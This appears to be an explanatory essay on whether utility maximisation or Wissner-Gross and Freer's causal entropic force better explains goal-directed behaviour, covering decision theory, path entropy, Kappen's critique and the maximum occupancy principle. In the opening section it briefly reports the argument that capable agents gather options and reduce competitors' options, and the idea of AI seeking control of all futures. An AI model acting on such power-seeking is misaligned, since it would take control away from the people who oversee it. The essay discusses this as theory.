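# Whether utility maximisation or a thermodynamic principle better explains goal-directed behaviour

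## The two explanations and the terms they rely on

Goal-directed behaviour arrives at the same kind of result by different routes. A mouse reaches the cheese from several starting points in a maze, and a good chess player wins against many different defences. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers usually explain such behaviour by the goal. In their account, an agent (the person, animal or program that is choosing) prefers some outcomes to others and picks actions that lead to the ones it prefers. If it also gathers money, tools or safe positions, it does so because these help it get what it wants.

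The physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross reversed this order. In *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk at TEDxBeaconStreet, Wissner-Gross (2013) described intelligence as a physical process that acts to maximise future freedom of action. Goal seeking, he argued, follows from that drive, so people try to win at chess because of what winning makes possible afterwards. The talk built on *Causal Entropic Forces*, in which Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer (2013) simulated simple mechanical systems under a force that pushed them towards states with more varied futures. A cart swung a pole upright and balanced it, and discs moved in ways that resembled simple tool use and cooperation, although the simulation gave them no such task. In a short essay for Edge, *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross called these abilities "side effects of a deeper dynamical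 process". The boldest version of the claim, in the io9 interview *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, is that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control all possible futures, whereas most people had assumed that intelligence comes first.

The next year, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) replied that capable agents do keep their options open, but because options are instrumental to utility. An agent that maximises utility will therefore increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors. The two sides expect much of the same behaviour, but disagree about whether keeping options open explains the pursuit of utility or results from it. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) returns to the option-first idea, describing agents that choose actions according to the diversity of their future options.

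### Utility functions and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that if only the order of the numbers matters and the set of options is finite, a utility function exists under only two conditions. The agent's preferences must be complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A).

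Choices under risk depend on how much a person likes each option, not just on the order of preference. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how much the traveller likes Bangkok by offering a lottery between the other two cities and adjusting the odds until the traveller is equally happy with the lottery or Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is also three quarters of the way up. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the traveller's preferences fix the relative distances between the cities' utilities.

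Those distances can change a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it.

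In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed under what conditions such numbers exist. Their theorem adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. An agent's preferences over gambles meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

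The conditions rule out some choices that people make, as a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais shows. One ticket is drawn from a hat of 100. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the second gamble. If u is utility, the first choice requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function over sums of money can meet both requirements.

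The contradiction depends on defining utility only over sums of money. It disappears if the outcome also includes the regret of having turned down a certain $2,400. More generally, Grace (2021), setting out an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, notes that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. Her example is a creature that just twitches on the ground, which perfectly maximises a function that assigns a 1 to whatever it does. The claim that an agent maximises some utility function therefore excludes no behaviour unless we restrict what the function may depend on. The standard explanation needs claims that do exclude some behaviour, such as "the mouse wants cheese".

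The theorem also does not show what is in the agent's head. It starts from preferences and ends with a way of representing them. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems of this type cannot establish what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are. One reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone whose choices fit expected utility can equally be represented as an agent who fails to maximise it and whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a preference is. Some economists treat it as only a pattern of choice, in which case a utility function summarises behaviour and can hardly explain it. Most philosophers treat it as a judgement that produces the choice. Such a judgement could explain the choice, but the theorem provides no evidence that the agent makes it. On either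 reading, as the encyclopedia's decision theory entry concedes, expected utility theory cannot explain why the agent has these preferences and not others. Wissner-Gross's proposal is an attempt to explain this.

### Reinforcement learning

AI researchers often work with rewards where economists work with utilities. Reward is the central quantity in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that earlier work often models an agent's preferences with a utility or reward function, and cites theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as the justification.

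At each step the program is in some state, such as a square of a maze. It takes an action, such as moving left. It lands in a new state and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the program can expect from there if it keeps to that policy, usually with later rewards counting for less:

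V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from state s

Here γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Suppose a crumb worth 0.5 is one step to the left, a cheese worth 1 is three steps to the right, and the run ends when the program reaches either one. With γ = 0.9, going left has value 0.5 and going right has value 0.9² = 0.81, so going right is better. With γ = 0.6, going right has value only 0.6² = 0.36, so going left is better. Learning means changing the policy to increase its value.

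In reinforcement learning, a designer can use a task reward, such as +1 for winning a game, or an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from its own situation, for example from how varied its possible futures are. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes one option-first proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, in the same value form as above, with the unpredictability of the agent's actions and of the states that follow in place of a task reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with either explanation. A program that learns well shows that the method works for the chosen reward, but doesn't show which kind of reward better describes a mouse.

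### Two kinds of entropy

The option-first side measures how varied the possible futures are with Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Entropy is the negative sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, H = −Σ p log p, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Four equally likely futures have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, because the outcome would rarely surprise an observer even though all four futures are still possible.

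Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity that never decreases in an isolated system. It rises when a hot drink cools in a cold room. Its formula resembles Shannon's, which leads to confusion between the two kinds of entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer define causal path entropy by applying Shannon's formula to the paths a system may take from its present state up to a fixed time, then multiplying by Boltzmann's constant. This gives the result the units of thermodynamic entropy, but the probabilities are still those of future paths, and the second law of thermodynamics does not require path entropy to rise. When a ball rolls into a hole and comes to rest, friction turns its motion into heat and thermodynamic entropy rises, but the ball's path entropy falls because fewer paths are open to it.

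Thermodynamic entropy and path entropy are related because both can be understood as measures of what an observer does not know. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) presents entropy, as physicists now understand it, as less a fact about the world than a reflection of observers' ignorance. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) reads Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea in a similar way, as an assertion about our knowledge of a system's future, in which every available path gets the same probability. Path entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths. The two entropies are still different quantities, since not knowing how the molecules in a gas are arranged differs from not knowing where a cart will be in ten seconds.

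### Producing entropy, having futures, having control

The option-first literature uses the word "entropy" in connection with three principles that it tends to treat as one. *Causal Entropic Forces* opens with physical systems that maximise entropy production, the rate at which they create thermodynamic entropy. By the end of the paper, the agents are maximising the diversity of their accessible future paths. The 2013 talk goes further. A video clip describes software that maximises "the production of long-term entropy", then the speaker talks of keeping options open and, soon afterwards, of an urge to take control of all possible futures.

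An artificial example shows how the three differ. A person in a room presses four buttons at random. In the first version, the room has four doors and each button opens a different one. In the second, pressing any button opens one of the four doors at random. In the third, the room has a single door, which every button opens, and an electric heater running at full power.

| Room | Entropy production | Variety of futures | Control over the future |
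|---|---|---|---|
| Each button opens its own door | low | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Any button opens a random door | low | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One door and a heater | high | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The column for control uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later. It is the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the outcome, or the maximum of H(outcome) − H(outcome given action) over all the ways the agent might distribute its choices. This is 2 − 0 = 2 bits with honest buttons and 2 − 2 = 0 bits with scrambled ones. As Kiefer points out, empowerment covers both the variety of outcomes and the agent's control over them. Causal path entropy covers only variety, so it would be the same for the two four-door rooms if the paths record only which door opens. Empowerment also measures a capacity, whether or not the agent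 uses it. If the person with honest buttons habitually presses just one, the outcomes no longer vary, but empowerment stays at 2 bits.

Strictly, only entropy production is a thermodynamic principle. An experiment in which driven matter gives off more heat is evidence about entropy production, but it provides little evidence about whether animals like to keep their options open. Nor is a program's success at playing by keeping its options open evidence that heat played any role.

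### What "deeper" could mean

Wissner-Gross's word "deeper" can mean at least three things, and a principle may be deeper in one sense and not in the others.

One way to judge whether a principle is deeper than another is to see if the other follows from it with fewer assumptions. The argument that goal seeking follows from freedom of action is a claim of this sort, and so is the reverse argument that agents with almost any goal will want options. Deriving option-seeking from utility maximisation counts for little if it shows only that some utility function fits the behaviour, since some utility function fits any behaviour. The causal entropic force seems more constrained because it has only two adjustable numbers, its strength and its time horizon. But Wissner-Gross and Freer got interesting behaviour only when both were large enough relative to the energy and timing of the simulated system,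 so the values have to suit the system.

An explanation can also be "deeper" in the sense that the process it describes produced the systems the other explanation describes. Perhaps the flow of energy through matter produced organisms, which then developed goals. Physics would then explain why goal-seekers exist, but they would not necessarily seek what the process favoured. Natural selection, for example, favours genes that spread, but a hungry mouse looks for food without thinking about its descendants.

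The last sense is prediction, where one principle correctly forecasts behaviour that the other does not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe utilities to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. The paper compares a system's behaviour with that of agents pursuing a given utility function at every level of competence, so a clumsy mouse can still count as seeking cheese. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) identify problems with such measures. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so we cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one that is wandering. Even when there is cheese, the same path is consistent with wanting that piece, wanting any piece, or wanting to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness describes the fit between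 a formal model and a system, and is not an objective property of the system.

Researchers can still compare how well two models fit the same mouse's behaviour despite that conclusion, provided they test cases where the models' predictions differ. One such case is cheese in a cage whose door locks behind any animal that enters. A mouse seeking cheese would go in, while a mouse keeping as many futures open as possible would stay out. If the mouse goes in, a defender of the option-first view can still answer that a fed mouse has more futures than a starved one, given a long enough horizon. That answer is fair only if the researcher chose the horizon before releasing the mouse.

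## The causal entropic force and whether its mathematics holds

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can crumple in far more ways than they can lie straight. Take a chain of four links, each pointing left or right, with one end fixed. Only one arrangement puts the free end four links to the right. Four arrangements put it two links to the right, and six bring it back to the fixed end. Collisions with surrounding molecules keep flipping the links at random, so the free end tends to drift to where the arrangements are most numerous, and anyone holding it out feels a pull. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

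F = T ∇S

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings, and S is the chain's entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant k_B times the logarithm of the number of arrangements. The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest.

Entropic forces can produce order. *Entropically Driven Agents* gives examples including hard spheres that settle into crystals and tiny suspended particles that assemble into structures without an explicit bonding force. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the formula for these forces but replaced the entropy of a system's present states with the entropy of its possible future paths.

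### From arrangements to paths

In the rubber band, S counts arrangements at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead count whole paths lasting a fixed time τ, and put all the paths that begin in the same present state into one group. The state "the cart is here, moving at this speed" then stands for everything that could happen to the cart in the next τ seconds. Its causal path entropy is

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

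where X is the present state and the sum (an integral, for continuous motion) runs over every path that starts there. The system has surroundings, such as a gas whose molecules jostle it, and the probability of a path takes in everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. The causal entropic force is then

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the current state X₀

Before Wissner-Gross and Freer, physicists had defined entropies over paths, but they usually grouped the paths by quantities averaged over time. A recent example of this approach is *Fluctuation-Response Design Rules for Nonequilibrium Flows* (2026), which derives forces from how a path entropy changes with long-run averages, such as how often a system jumps between two states. Such a force summarises a process and cannot act on a particle at a given moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer group paths by the particles' current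 positions and argue that their gradient therefore "can be treated as a real microscopic force".

The force has two adjustable parameters, the time horizon τ and the strength T_c. T_c is called the "causal path temperature" and is separate from the temperature of the surroundings, T_r.

For their simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer assume that the surroundings give the system a random kick at short, regular intervals. They then derive a more practical formula:

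F = −(2T_c / T_r) Σ f(0) Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

where f(0) is the first kick on each path. In effect, we imagine many possible futures, note which way the first kick went in each, and average those directions, giving more weight to directions that open up more varied futures. If futures that begin with a kick to the left are the more varied, the force points left.

According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, if τ shrinks to zero, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic.

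### A walker in a corridor

Suppose a walker in a corridor of three cells can stay put or move to an adjacent cell at each step. If it starts at the centre, it can move to either end, which leaves two choices for the second step, or stay, which leaves three, so there are 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 two-step paths. If it starts at an end, it can stay, which leaves two choices, or move to the centre, which leaves three, so there are 2 + 3 = 5 paths. If all paths are equally likely, the path entropy is k_B ln 7 at the centre and k_B ln 5 at the ends, so the force pushes the walker towards the centre.

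Joining the ends of the corridor makes a ring in which every cell has 3 × 3 = 9 two-step paths. The walker has more freedom than in the corridor, but no force acts on it, because the force depends only on differences between neighbouring states. This is the first of the three cases in which the force vanishes. In the other two, each cell has exactly one path, either because the walker has no time to move or because its moves are fixed in advance, so the logarithm of the number of paths is zero everywhere.

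The corridor's walls create the preference, and the time horizon determines how far away a wall can be and still affect it. In a corridor of seven cells, the numbers of two-step paths are 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8 and 5, so a walker in the middle three cells has no preference between them. With three steps, the numbers become 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22 and 13, and the walker prefers the exact centre. The same pattern appears in the simplest of Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, where the force pushes a particle to the middle of a box.

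### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the causal entropic force is zero everywhere for the kind of system Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated, even though the corridor example makes the principle look sound.

Kappen's argument covers any system that moves in steps according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t)) + noise

The function f can include gravity, springs, friction or anything else that depends on the present state. The noise is a random kick drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Such a system is Markov, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state.

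For a Markov system, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the places where the system might be by then:

S(x₀) = s(x₀) + average of s(x₁) + … + average of s(x_{T−1})

In one dimension, and leaving out Boltzmann's constant, the entropy of a single step is the entropy of a bell curve with variance ν:

s(x) = ½ ln(2πeν)

The function f does not appear in this formula because it moves the centre of the bell curve without changing its width. If ν is the same in every state, every step contributes the same amount, and a path of T steps has entropy (T/2) ln(2πeν) wherever it starts. The gradient and the force are therefore both zero. The result holds for steps of any length. Since the examples in the 2013 paper all have noise of this kind, Kappen concluded that causal entropy cannot explain the behaviour in them.

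A pole balanced upright can end up in more varied positions than one hanging down, but its possible paths need not have higher entropy. For example, suppose a ball near a hilltop doubles its distance from the top at each step, while a ball in a valley halves its distance from the bottom. Each also receives an independent Gaussian kick of variance ν at every step. After two steps, the variance of the ball's position is 5ν on the hilltop and 1.25ν in the valley. But each path corresponds to exactly one pair of kicks, and the kicks are equally varied in both places, so the path entropy is ln(2πeν) in both. An agent that valued varied destinations would therefore choose the hilltop, while one that valued path entropy would have no preference.

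The same cancellation occurs in *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on empowerment in mobile agents. Gaussian noise of constant size adds the same entropy in every state, so it doesn't affect which states rank highest. The ranking depends instead on the range of next states that the agent can produce by its own actions.

Kappen's result is consistent with the corridor example because the walker's randomness varies from cell to cell. If the walker is equally likely to make any legal move, one step has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits at the centre and 1 bit at the ends. Putting these values into Kappen's sum gives 2.78 bits for two steps from the centre and 2.29 bits for two steps from an end, so the centre still has the higher total.

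### Continuous time

Kappen also considered whether the problem comes from dividing time into steps. When each step lasts a time dt, the variance of a kick is ν dt, so the entropy per step is ½ ln(2πeν dt). As dt shrinks, this entropy falls without limit while the number of steps grows. The total diverges, so there is no finite path entropy to take the gradient of.

Mathematicians get round this by measuring entropy relative to something. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and it can stay finite when both entropies diverge. Kappen compared the paths of the real system, which drifts according to f, with those of a reference system that has the same noise but drifts according to another function g. The relative entropy is

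K(x₀) = ½ × average of ∫ (f − g)² / ν dt

in one dimension. This does depend on the starting state, so it could supply a force. In control theory it has a familiar meaning: f − g is the steering that someone adds to the reference system, and K is the cost of that steering.

The result depends on g, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify. K is smallest when f equals g, meaning there is no steering. Anyone applying the result must therefore choose a reference system, and different choices make different states attractive. That weakens the claim that the force has only two adjustable numbers. *Fluctuation-Response Design Rules for Nonequilibrium Flows* does specify its reference process, in which every jump happens at a rate of one per unit of time.

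### What happens at the walls

Because the walls alone produced the force in the corridor, walls might also produce one when the noise is the same everywhere. Kappen distinguished two kinds of wall, absorbing and elastic. An absorbing wall removes any path that reaches it. Fewer paths survive from a starting point near the wall, so the entropy of the surviving paths can depend on where they start. Kappen observed that the reported behaviour would then come entirely from the interaction with the walls. An elastic wall makes the particle bounce. Kappen treated a path that bounces as the mirror image of one that carries straight on, so the bounce leaves the entropy unchanged. He added that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the collisions in all their examples as elastic.

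In their derivation, however, they state that paths that leave the allowed region have probability zero. This sounds like an absorbing wall, but it is also true of an elastic one, since a particle that bounces never gets outside. Suppose that in every cell of the corridor the walker receives a push to the left, a push to the right or no push, each with probability 1/3. The noise is now the same everywhere, as Kappen assumed, and the path entropy over two steps depends on how we treat a push into a wall.

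| Treatment of a push into the wall | From the centre | From either end |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the path and make the surviving paths equally likely | 2.81 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Leave the walker in its cell and record only the cell | 2.73 bits | 2.06 bits |
| Leave the walker in its cell and record the push as well | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The last row is closest to Kappen's elastic wall. All nine sequences of pushes remain distinct, and the preference for the centre disappears. In the second row, a walker pushed into the wall looks the same as one that received no push, and merging those cases lowers the entropy at the ends even though no path has been lost. Kappen's mirror-image argument therefore needs paths detailed enough to distinguish a particle that bounced from one that did not. Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths record momentum as well as position, and a bounce reverses momentum,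 so Kappen's argument seems to fit their case.

Treating Wissner-Gross and Freer's walls as absorbing would preserve the force but break a step in their derivation. To reach the formula with the kicks, they drop a term that is zero only if the total probability of all paths is the same from every starting point. Absorbing walls remove some paths, leaving 7/9 of the probability for paths that start at the centre of the corridor but only 5/9 for those that start at the ends. They would have to rescale the probabilities of the remaining paths, which their derivation does not do.

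Kappen identified one other case in which the path entropy may vary from state to state. If the entropy covers only some of the moving parts, those parts need not be Markov, because their next step can depend on something hidden, and the sum over steps then no longer holds. Kappen thought this might account for the simulations of tool use and cooperation, but not for the particle in the box or the pole. Even for the first two, the defence is awkward, because Wissner-Gross and Freer state that they measure path diversity over all the system's degrees of freedom, not only those that the force acts on.

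The physicist Enrique Canessa raised a different complaint in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*. Canessa (2013) stated that the main relations in Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper had already appeared in his own 2004 model of moving particles that form an elastic body, and set four pairs of equations side by side. The algebra is very similar, but Canessa assigns probabilities to the states a system may be in, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer assign them to paths into the future. His comment concerns who first wrote down equations of this form and does not address whether the force exists.

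Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to either comment. Kappen's objection succeeds against the force as they defined it, for systems with uniform noise and elastic walls. It does not refute the broader idea that an agent might prefer states with varied futures, since there are other ways to measure variety.

### Later versions of the principle

Researchers who took up the idea after 2013 mostly changed the definition, and some of the changes avoid Kappen's result.

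One change is to replace the probabilities that the noise produces with equal probabilities for all paths, as *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* does. The chance of entering a state is then proportional to the number of paths that lead on from it. If one door opens onto four further options and another onto just one, an agent that knows which is which takes the first door with probability 4/5. This is the path-counting version of the corridor, and Kappen's sum of noise entropies does not apply to it. Its weakness is that the answer depends on what we count as a separate path. If lines painted on the floor behind the second door divided its single option into ten, the odds would become 10 to 4 in its favour, even though only the description of the room had changed.

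Another change is to measure how much space a path covers. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, simulated discs that explore their surroundings with imaginary random walks. They define path entropy as Wissner-Gross and Freer do, but when they compute the force, they replace the probability of each walk with an estimate based on its radius of gyration, a measure of how far the walk's points lie from their average position. Walks near an obstacle are more cramped, so the disc moves away from it. A program can therefore produce option-seeking behaviour from an approximation even where exact path entropy would give no force. This does not show that Wissner-Gross and Freer's 2013 simulations worked in the same way.

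The third version is called environmental path-entropy, but it measures the entropy of what an agent would see along its possible paths, not of the paths themselves. Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, simulated a flock in open space. At each step, an agent can go straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn left or right. It considers every sequence of its own moves, typically six steps ahead, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences. It predicts what it would see at each point, then makes the initial move that leads to the most varied views. Many different paths give the same view, so the entropy no longer reduces to that of the kicks. The other agents make one place different from another, as the walls did in the corridor.

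An agent can use any of the three versions to rank states, but the rankings sometimes differ. A claim that a system "maximises its future options" therefore needs to specify the measure.

### Whether anything exerts the force

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the research was an attempt to describe intelligence as "a fundamentally thermodynamic process", and his Edge essay calls causal entropic forcing a "rudimentary physical process". Those descriptions would suit the pull of a rubber band. The rubber's molecules move between arrangements, and their collisions together produce the pull, so nobody has to calculate the entropy for it to occur. A simulation that included all the molecules would show the pull without anyone adding it.

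The causal entropic force has no such mechanism. A cart follows only one of its possible futures, so there is no collection of real paths to produce the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer offer an analogy with a chain molecule, in which T_c sets the rate at which paths turn into one another, but they call this collection of paths hypothetical. In their simulations, the program adds the force to the ordinary forces and random kicks acting on the system. The science writer Philip Ball, in a 2013 article for BBC Future, wrote that there was no real reason for the particles to obey it and that the researchers "just imposed that property".

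Ordinary matter also behaves differently. Gas molecules fill a box evenly rather than gathering in the middle, where they would have the most room to manoeuvre, and a hanging pendulum does not swing itself upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that if a particle in a box merely diffuses, its most likely position stays where it started, whereas the causal entropic force pushes it to the centre. The force is therefore an addition to the known physics of the box and does not follow from it.

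The size of T_c is further evidence that it functions as a parameter that sets how strongly the program responds to differences in path entropy, although it has the units of a temperature. In a rubber band, T is the temperature that a thermometer would show. In the cart-and-pole simulation, k_B T_c had to exceed the energy needed to lift the pole. Raising the centre of mass of a 100-gram pole by one metre takes about 1 joule, so T_c would have to be above 7 × 10²² kelvin, while the room around the pole would be at about 300 kelvin.

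*Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2019) compares the force calculated from the discs' imaginary random walks with a physical one. Random walks resemble flexible polymer chains, so if the walks were real and could not cross, the discs would behave like star-shaped polymers and repel each other equally in all directions, which is an ordinary entropic force. With imaginary walks, the discs instead line up in chains and, when the walks are longer, form a network of cells.

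An agent with a model of its surroundings could exert the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer propose that agents might estimate it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world, which would help them adapt to change and so might help them survive. The simulated agents in *Entropically Driven Agents* wander at random and stop when they touch at least two others, without sampling possible futures. In a real animal or robot, muscles or motors would produce the force, and food or a battery would supply the energy. Natural selection or a designer would explain why the agent followed the rule.

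This makes the causal entropic force a rule for choosing actions. It may be a good rule, and it may describe some animals well, but the second law of thermodynamics does not support it. A planner also does not need to turn its calculations into a force. Turner's agents take the action that scores best, and *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) replaces the force with a policy that occupies as many future paths as possible.

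## Reinforcement learning without a task reward

Unlike a causal entropic force, which needs something to exert it, a learning program needs only a reward to maximise, and that reward can be intrinsic. Two well-developed proposals that use intrinsic rewards are the maximum occupancy principle and empowerment. The maximum occupancy principle grew out of a method that AI researchers designed for agents that have a task.

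### The maximum-entropy objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, if one action is even slightly better than the others, the best policy takes it every time. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards the agent for being unpredictable. The agent maximises the expected total, over all its steps, of

r(s, a) + α H(A | s)

where r is the task reward, H(A | s) is the Shannon entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s, and α sets how much that entropy counts.

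Part of the idea comes from the reverse problem of inferring an expert's goal from the expert's behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. According to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), Brian Ziebart's answer was to choose, from all the policies that match the expert's average behaviour, the one with the highest "causal entropy", because it adds the least bias. "Causal" here means that each action may depend on past states but not on future ones. Ziebart's entropy measures the variety in the agent's own choices, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal path entropy measures the variety produced by random disturbances from the surroundings. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) credits the objective above to Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues in 2017.

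The value of a state under the best policy obeys what researchers call the soft value equation:

V(s) = α ln Σ exp( [r(s, a) + γ V(next)] / α )

The sum runs over the available actions, and V(next) is the average value of the states an action may lead to. The formula is a softened maximum. When α is tiny, the best action dominates the sum and V is close to the ordinary value, but the other actions count too when α is larger. For example, a state with one action worth 1 has value 1, and adding a second action worth 1 raises the value to 1 + α ln 2. The equation therefore assigns value to having options even when a task is present. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum.

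### Setting the reward to zero

With r = 0, only the entropy bonus remains. Suppose that every action has a certain result, that the run lasts a fixed number of steps, and that later steps count as much as earlier ones. With α = 1, the soft value equation becomes

exp V(s) = Σ exp V(next)

At the end of the run V is 0, so exp V is 1. One step earlier, exp V is the number of available actions. At each step before that, exp V is the sum of its values at the states reachable in one step, so exp V(s) is the number of paths that start at s, and V(s) is its logarithm. The walker was drawn to the centre of the three-cell corridor because seven two-step paths start there, compared with five at either end.

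The policy weights each move by the number of paths that follow it. For an agent at the centre with two steps left, staying leaves three paths and moving to either end leaves two. The agent therefore stays with probability 3/7 and moves to each end with probability 2/7. On the last step it chooses evenly among the available moves, so each of the seven paths has probability 1/7. This is a special case of a formula in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), in which the probability of a path grows with the exponential of its total reward. If every path has zero total reward and each move has a certain outcome, all paths are equally likely.

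Without a reward, α only rescales every value and has no effect on behaviour. Now suppose a piece of cheese worth 1 lies at the left end and vanishes after the first move. Going left then has weight 2 × exp(1/α), against 3 for staying and 2 for going right. With α = 1 the agent goes left 52% of the time, and with α = 0.25 it does so 96% of the time.

The agent favours some actions over others only if states differ in how many actions they offer. If every state offers the same number, as in the ring of cells, the best policy is to act at random, and *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) gives the value of a state as the number of steps left times the logarithm of the number of actions. Chance also matters, because the equation averages logarithms, not counts. A coin toss between a state with one path and a state with nine is worth ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 9 = ln 3, the same as a certain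 three paths, although the average count is five. The agent is therefore averse to gambles that might leave it with few options.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, turned the zero-reward case into a theory of behaviour. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that agents aim to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food, money and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving. The value of a state is the expected total of

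α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

over all future steps, with later steps discounted by γ. The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The second is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen, so it measures how unpredictable the world's response is. The weight α must be positive, while β may be zero.

They also give a reason for using entropy rather than another measure of variety. They require that taking a less probable path brings a larger gain in occupancy, that the gain varies smoothly with the probability, and that the occupancy of a long path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Probabilities multiply along a path while gains have to add, so the gain must depend on the logarithm of the probability. The argument supports entropy as a measure of occupancy, but it is not evidence that animals maximise occupancy.

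When β = 0, the principle is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning without a task reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used this form to train a simulated four-legged robot, running a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, soft actor-critic, with all rewards set to zero. Their additions to the older method are the second term and the claim about whether reward is a means to occupancy or occupancy a means to reward.

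The second term is easily confused with another quantity also called state entropy. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) uses this other quantity, which is the entropy of the share of time the agent spends in each state over the long run. An agent that always steps clockwise around a ring of four cells spends equal time in each, so it scores 2 bits on that measure, the maximum. The same agent scores zero under the maximum occupancy principle, because its actions and their results are completely predictable.

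Kappen's objection to the causal entropic force applies only to the β term of this objective. If the noise is the same everywhere, the β term adds the same amount in every state where the agent can still act, so it cannot make one such state better than another on the next step. The α term can, because the agent's choices can be more restricted in some states than in others.

An agent in a state that ends all action can only remain in that state. Both entropies are zero from then on, so the state's value is 0, the lowest possible under the principle. Suppose an agent has two actions in a safe room, both of which keep it there, and two on a ledge beside the room, where it can either step back into the room or jump to its death. With β = 0, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the room's value is ln 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 ln 2. On the ledge, the odds of stepping back rather than jumping are exp(0.9 ×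 10 ln 2) = 512 to 1, compared with even odds for an agent acting at random.

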